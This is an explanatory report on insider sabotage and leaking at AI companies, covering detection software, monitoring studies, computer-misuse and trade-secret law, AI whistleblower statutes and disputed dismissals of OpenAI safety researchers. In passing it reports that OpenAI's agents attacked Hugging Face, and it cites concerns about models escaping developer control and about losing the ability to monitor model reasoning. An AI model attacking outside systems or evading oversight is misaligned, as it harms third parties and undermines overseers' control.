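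Reports of a specific threat are much more useful, because few harmless people say that they have kept a password and plan to wipe the storage. In 31% of the cases in that study, someone else knew something about the insider's plans or actions. If colleagues always reported such knowledge, and only one harmless employee in 10,000 was falsely reported, about a quarter of the reports would be correct. Employers therefore have good reason to ask staff to report threats and preparations for damage, but not moods or personalities.

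Colleagues often won't report what they know, because they take a threat as a joke or fear getting a friend dismissed. Others may report someone because they dislike him. An engineer who keeps complaining about poor security, as Han Bing did, can also look disgruntled to the manager, so it helps if reports go to someone else. Unless the threat is immediate, a sensible first response is to talk to the engineer and quietly check what she could delete.

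### Software that flags unusual activity

Some detection software learns each employee's normal activity, such as when she logs in, which files she opens and how much data she copies. It then flags activity that differs from her past behaviour or from that of people in similar jobs. Other systems use fixed rules, such as raising an alert when anyone copies more than a set amount of data to a USB drive. Either method can raise a false alarm when an engineer logs in at three in the morning because a training run has crashed. Both also detect actions rather than intentions, so sabotage may already have begun when the alert arrives.

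To test such software properly, researchers would need real companies' activity logs, including those of real saboteurs. *Chimera* notes that employers rarely share these logs because they contain private and confidential information. Many researchers therefore use a simulated dataset from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme behind the 2005 case study. It contains the emails, logins, file access, web browsing and device use of an invented organisation's staff, some of whom are malicious insiders.

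*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used this data to compare a system based on simple rules and thresholds with one that combined evidence from behaviour, emails and the order of events. The first system raised 79.72 false alarms a day and the second raised 6.32, which is a large improvement but still about 2,300 false alarms a year. The paper wrongly calls the CERT data "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", which makes its results look more applicable to real companies than they are.

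The simulated staff are also simpler than real ones. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the CERT data covers only a limited range of behaviour, though the paper offers a rival simulated dataset and so has a reason to stress the older one's faults. The CERT design does not guarantee that different records of the same event agree. The data contains no chat threads, work tickets or descriptions of code changes, which are a large part of an engineer's working day, and the listed records include nothing like a training run or a deleted checkpoint. A newer simulation could add all of these, but its saboteurs would still do only what its designers had thought of.

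Test data also usually contains far too many insider threats, so a method that scores well in a test can be nearly useless in a real workplace. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write system log messages, 1% of which contained signs of an insider threat, a share they describe as reflecting real-world data. If 1% of the invented company's staff were saboteurs, 48% of the people flagged by the detector described earlier would be saboteurs. If only one in 10,000 were, that figure would fall below 1%.

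Gelman and colleagues then tested how well Claude and GPT-4o could find the suspicious messages. Claude did better on almost every measure, but it had written the messages, which may have given it an advantage.

In several of the known cases, a simple alert for any use of a login that the employer should have closed would have been enough. Kandula Nagaraju and Wang both used such logins. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to use one, so the alert would produce few false alarms. An analyst must also see the alert quickly, because Muneeb Akhter's alleged deletions took less than an hour.

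### Does monitoring reduce misconduct?

Employers also hope that monitoring will deter people who know about it. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of 392 restaurants in the United States that installed software to detect theft by waiters. One common trick was to take a customer's cash and then cancel the sale. Each week, the software sent managers a list of the most blatant cases.

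The supplier's installation team worked through the restaurants in an order apparently unrelated to how much theft each had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with others still waiting for it. Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, while weekly revenue rose by about $2,975, or 7%. The improvement came mainly from existing staff changing their behaviour. Pierce and colleagues repeated this finding in the version they published in 2015.

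*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes a field experiment at a telemarketing company, which also found that monitoring can deter cheating. Callers asked people for charitable donations and earned bonuses for pledges, and managers rang some of the donors to confirm the pledges. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the study covered 768 employees, and the company reported fewer false pledges back to them so that its checks seemed weaker. Cheating increased, but many callers stayed honest. Whether they cheated was related to how well they felt the company treated them.

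*Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reports a study in which monitored employees were more likely to break rules than unmonitored ones. One of the researchers, Chase Thiel, told BRINK that people under frequent monitoring feel less in control of their choices and therefore less responsible for them. He said the effect was weaker in organisations that generally treated their staff well.

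In their meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitoring was associated with slightly more misconduct across 11 samples with 2,815 people (a correlation of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.16). This accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct. The measures relied on reports by workers or their colleagues and included minor offences such as browsing the internet at work. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since employers with more misconduct have more reason to monitor.

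The same analysis linked monitoring with slightly lower job satisfaction and more stress, and found no improvement in performance. Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions about stress and performance from 94 samples totalling 23,461 workers.

These findings are compatible, because the restaurants and the telemarketing company checked for one kind of cheating that staff could easily recognise as wrong, while many of the other studies looked at monitoring in general. The restaurant and telemarketing studies are also better evidence of cause and effect. Narrow checks probably reduce the conduct they target, and broad surveillance may make staff slightly more resentful without making them work better.

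None of these studies measured sabotage. A dishonest waiter steals small amounts repeatedly and has to consider the chance of getting caught each time, whereas a saboteur may act only once, after losing the job, when the employer can no longer threaten dismissal. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 case study had not considered how severe the consequences might be, which suggests that the prospect of detection would deter them less than it would a dishonest waiter.

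Heavy monitoring can also make it harder to hire. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites research by Holt, Lang and Sutton (2017) suggesting that applicants may be less likely to accept a job at a company that monitors its employees heavily. Applicants also saw such a company as less ethical, even when it gave the usual justifications. AI companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and recording everything employees type could put those candidates off. Recording who deletes checkpoints or changes shared training code intrudes much less, and it covers the actions that could do the most damage.

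## Where does the law draw the line between sabotage, leaking and whistleblowing?

Deleting an employer's files without permission is a crime in the United States, Britain and China, even if the employer treated the culprit badly. Passing confidential files to somebody else may be a crime, a breach of contract or a protected act, depending on what the files contain and who receives them. An engineer who reports a danger to a regulator often has legal protection, but she usually has much less if she tells a journalist or an outside researcher.

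The evidence on these questions comes from statutes and court rulings and, for recent disputes at AI companies, from statements by the two sides.

### Damage without permission in the United States

American prosecutors usually charge saboteurs under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The act makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command to a computer and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. "Damage" means any harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so it includes altering figures and locking people out as well as deleting files. The maximum sentence for a first offence is generally ten years if, for example, the victims lose at least $5,000 within a year. That threshold may explain why Davis Lu's lawyers put Eaton's loss below $5,000.

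A US federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that an employee's permission to delete files as part of routine work does not authorise them to harm the employer. The court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, who ran computer operations at a Texas software company called ClickMotive. In 2011, after the company dismissed a colleague who was his friend, Thomas deleted backup files, interfered with the system that alerted staff to faults, and left a resignation letter. He argued that the damage was not unauthorised because his job allowed him to delete files.

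By the same reasoning, Mara's permission to delete old checkpoints would not protect her if she used it to destroy a training run out of spite. Prosecutors would still have to prove that she meant to cause damage. Intent is fairly easy to prove when a logic bomb has its author's name in it, but very hard to prove when an engineer has chosen a bad setting for a run.

### When a working login is not permission

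The CFAA also punishes people who obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. For years, courts disagreed about whether this covered employees who used a valid login for a forbidden purpose.

David Nosal left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry in 2004 and recruited people who still worked there to help him start a rival. They used their valid logins to download confidential data. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the employees were allowed to access the data, even though they broke rules about how to use it. Nosal had argued that a broader reading would make it a crime to check basketball scores at work.

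Other charges arose because the helpers, after they had also left, got back into the system with the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked at Korn/Ferry. In 2016 the court ruled two to one that this was access without authorisation, because Korn/Ferry had withdrawn their permission and a colleague could not restore it by sharing a password.

The Supreme Court settled part of the wider disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule is enough to close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

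This open question would matter in a case like Wang's in Beijing, where the employer announced in a work chat that his department would lose its right to use a server but left his login working. An American defence lawyer could argue that the working login meant he was still authorised to use the server. That argument might help against a charge of unauthorised access, but it would not excuse deleting another department's files.

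A dismissed engineer has a weaker argument, because American courts have generally treated the end of a job as the end of permission, even if the employer forgets to close the account. An employer can remove most of the remaining doubt by stating in the dismissal letter that all access has ended.

### Britain and China

Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer with the intention of impairing a system, hindering access to it or making its data less reliable. Recklessness about these effects is also enough. The maximum sentence is ten years. An act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer has not consented to it, even if whoever did it had a working password.

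In 2006, Britain's High Court heard the case of a teenager who had flooded a company with emails after it dismissed him. His lawyers argued that anyone with an email address consents to receiving emails. The court held that this consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system.

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law covers deleting, altering or adding to a computer system's functions, data or programs in violation of state rules, if the consequences are serious. The sentence is up to five years, or at least five if the consequences are especially serious. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person wanted revenge, so Wang's apparent motive, to free storage for private work, did not prevent his conviction.

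China's thresholds for serious loss are low. Under a 2011 interpretation by the country's highest court and prosecution office, a loss of 10,000 yuan counts as serious and 50,000 yuan as especially serious, and the loss includes the cost of restoring data. This helps explain why Han Bing received a long sentence for sabotage at Lianjia, where repairs cost about 180,000 yuan.

### Taking files instead of destroying them

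Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

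In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. To prove espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew this when he took the files, as Mint reported. The theft convictions stood because they require only that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Ding had founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

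Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Lu's sentence for sabotage was about four times as long, although Ding took secrets from one of the world's leading AI developers. Judges weigh many things besides the kind of offence, so two cases cannot show that American courts treat destruction more severely than theft.

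The trade-secret statute also forbids destroying information, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit. An engineer who deletes a model purely for revenge would not normally meet that condition. One who publishes model weights out of spite is a harder case, because competitors could profit even if she did not care whether they did. Either way, her employer could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

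In 2016, Congress exempted people from liability under federal and state trade-secret laws for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The exemption applies to anyone, including former employees and contractors. It does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper or breaking into a computer to get the documents.

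### Does punishment deter people acting in anger?

Chhabria said deterring others was one reason Ding had to go to prison. Ding's lawyers had argued that the publicity and the end of his career were deterrent enough. Neither side could point to research on resentful engineers, and there seems to be no study of whether longer sentences reduce insider sabotage.

The closest evidence on whether the law deters sabotage comes from the 2005 case study, in which most saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences might be. But the study leaves out anyone who was deterred by the thought of prison, so it cannot show how many such people there are.

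Individual cases are also inconclusive. The Akhter twins had already been to prison, and Sohaib allegedly expected a raid while the deletions were still under way. But some saboteurs plan ahead, which gives them time to consider the risk, though they may not do so.

Criminologists have generally found that a high chance of being caught deters crime more than a long sentence does. If that is true of sabotage, a company might deter more people by telling staff that it logs who deletes what than by reminding them of the ten-year maximum sentence.

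### Three laws for people who report danger

No general federal law in the United States protects people in private companies who report that an AI system is dangerous. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's also covers some dangers to public health or safety. A dangerous model may not break any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that employees should not have to identify a broken law before they can safely warn the government.

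| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, with the AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but not contractors | Workers, contractors, trainees, applicants and others | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of law; catastrophic dangers, if risk is part of their job | Breaches of EU law in listed fields and of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, security lapses that could allow theft |
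| Whom they can tell | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities | The employer, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| People who have left | No mention in its definition of a covered employee | Explicitly included | Explicitly included |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applied to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending in November 2026 |

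California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any of their employees can report a suspected breach of law, such as a false public statement about safety. Only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

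That danger must involve a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. It must also take a listed form, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. It also warns that people can rarely calculate the harm in advance, and that this uncertainty could discourage them from reporting.

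Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. They must also send a quarterly summary to directors and officers, except any whom a report implicates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law firm cites civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The institute writes that the fine for retaliation itself is at most $10,000, which is a small sum for a company of that size. Employees who suffer retaliation can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater threat.

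Late amendments listed by the California State Assembly removed contractors from the bill's protections. This matters because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. An engineer dismissed for a report she made as an employee can still bring a claim, but her position is less certain if she first reports the danger after leaving.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, including former workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally respond within three months. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. It also requires developers of the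 most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattack, so leaving a model's weights badly secured could be a reportable breach.

The directive also separates whistleblowing from hacking. A person who reports a breach is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Mara could therefore report a hidden safety test that she read in the course of her work. If she used a former colleague's password to find it after her dismissal, she could face prosecution for that, no matter how important the test was.

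In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced a broader bill in May 2025. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would require only that they reasonably believe the problem exists. A person who wins a claim would get their job back and double their lost pay. Employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights.

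The bill defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or other means. If someone warns that one angry administrator could delete a model and all its backups, that risk does not fit the definition. It might still count as a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that would be hard to argue if only the company stood to lose.

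In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the protections have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

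### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. Nobody has accused any of them of sabotage.

A month earlier, the technology news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist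 at the safety research organisation Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public and that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not approved for communication,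 but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

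Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

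The published evidence does not settle the dispute. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account because the company has not published its findings, though employers often keep such matters private. The timing fits both versions, because the investigation followed a suspected leak but the three had also spent months pressing the company on safety. OpenAI might also have found real breaches and punished them more severely because of who committed them. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages, which Korbak says are a common security practice in Silicon Valley.

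Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

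Whistleblower law may do little to resolve such a case. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to managers and authorities, but neither lists outside safety groups such as METR. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic, for example, has told its employees to share information with METR staff except in certain categories, including model design.

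### Can security rules silence critics?

The best-documented example of a company restricting criticism is OpenAI, which until 2024 asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them.

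The written terms and OpenAI's retreat are much stronger evidence than either side's account of a dismissal. But the terms restricted criticism directly, without any claim that it would endanger security. To show that a company had misused a security rule, a dismissed employee would have to prove that the company enforced the rule because of what she said.

Other dismissals are suggestive but disputed. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected the safety of its Grok chatbot. He claims he lost his job shortly before he was due to present safety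 concerns to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). SB 53 was not yet in force when he was dismissed, so Kim would have to rely on other law.

Broad rules allow selective enforcement. If most researchers sometimes discuss work on an unapproved app, a manager who wants to remove a critic can usually find a real violation. California law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The proposed federal act uses a similar test.

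Security rules also have a legitimate purpose, as Ding's thefts show, and companies may soon face more pressure to enforce them. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report their vetting and insider-threat measures, and incidents such as theft and sabotage, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company can reduce the risk of abuse by writing down its reasons for a dismissal and having someone outside the employee's management chain review them.

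Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has a personal stake, and OpenAI says it encourages criticism. But the fear would be understandable even if the company were right about the three, because employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell how to avoid the same fate.

### Would safe channels for complaint reduce sabotage?

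Employees who can get a problem fixed have less reason to take revenge over it, so listening to complaints could plausibly prevent some sabotage. Han Bing felt that Lianjia had ignored his warnings, and Tian Keyu says his complaints changed nothing. But nobody has compared them with similar people whose employers listened.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing sabotage before and after companies introduced a complaint channel, using companies that did so at different times. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. CERT's small survey on supportive employers did not test complaint channels separately.

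Whistleblower channels also cover only a few of the complaints behind known sabotage. The saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied were mostly angry about dismissals, disputes and demotions. An engineer who thinks her bonus was unfair has nothing to report under SB 53, and the EU directive generally excludes purely personal disputes with an employer. An ordinary grievance procedure or an appeal against dismissal is more relevant to these complaints.

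A reporting channel that nobody answers may make an angry employee more resentful, because it is another example of being ignored. The monthly updates under SB 53 and the EU's response deadline reduce that risk, but an employer can meet both requirements and still refuse to change anything. Whistleblower protections are worth having because they help expose dangers, whether or not they also prevent sabotage.
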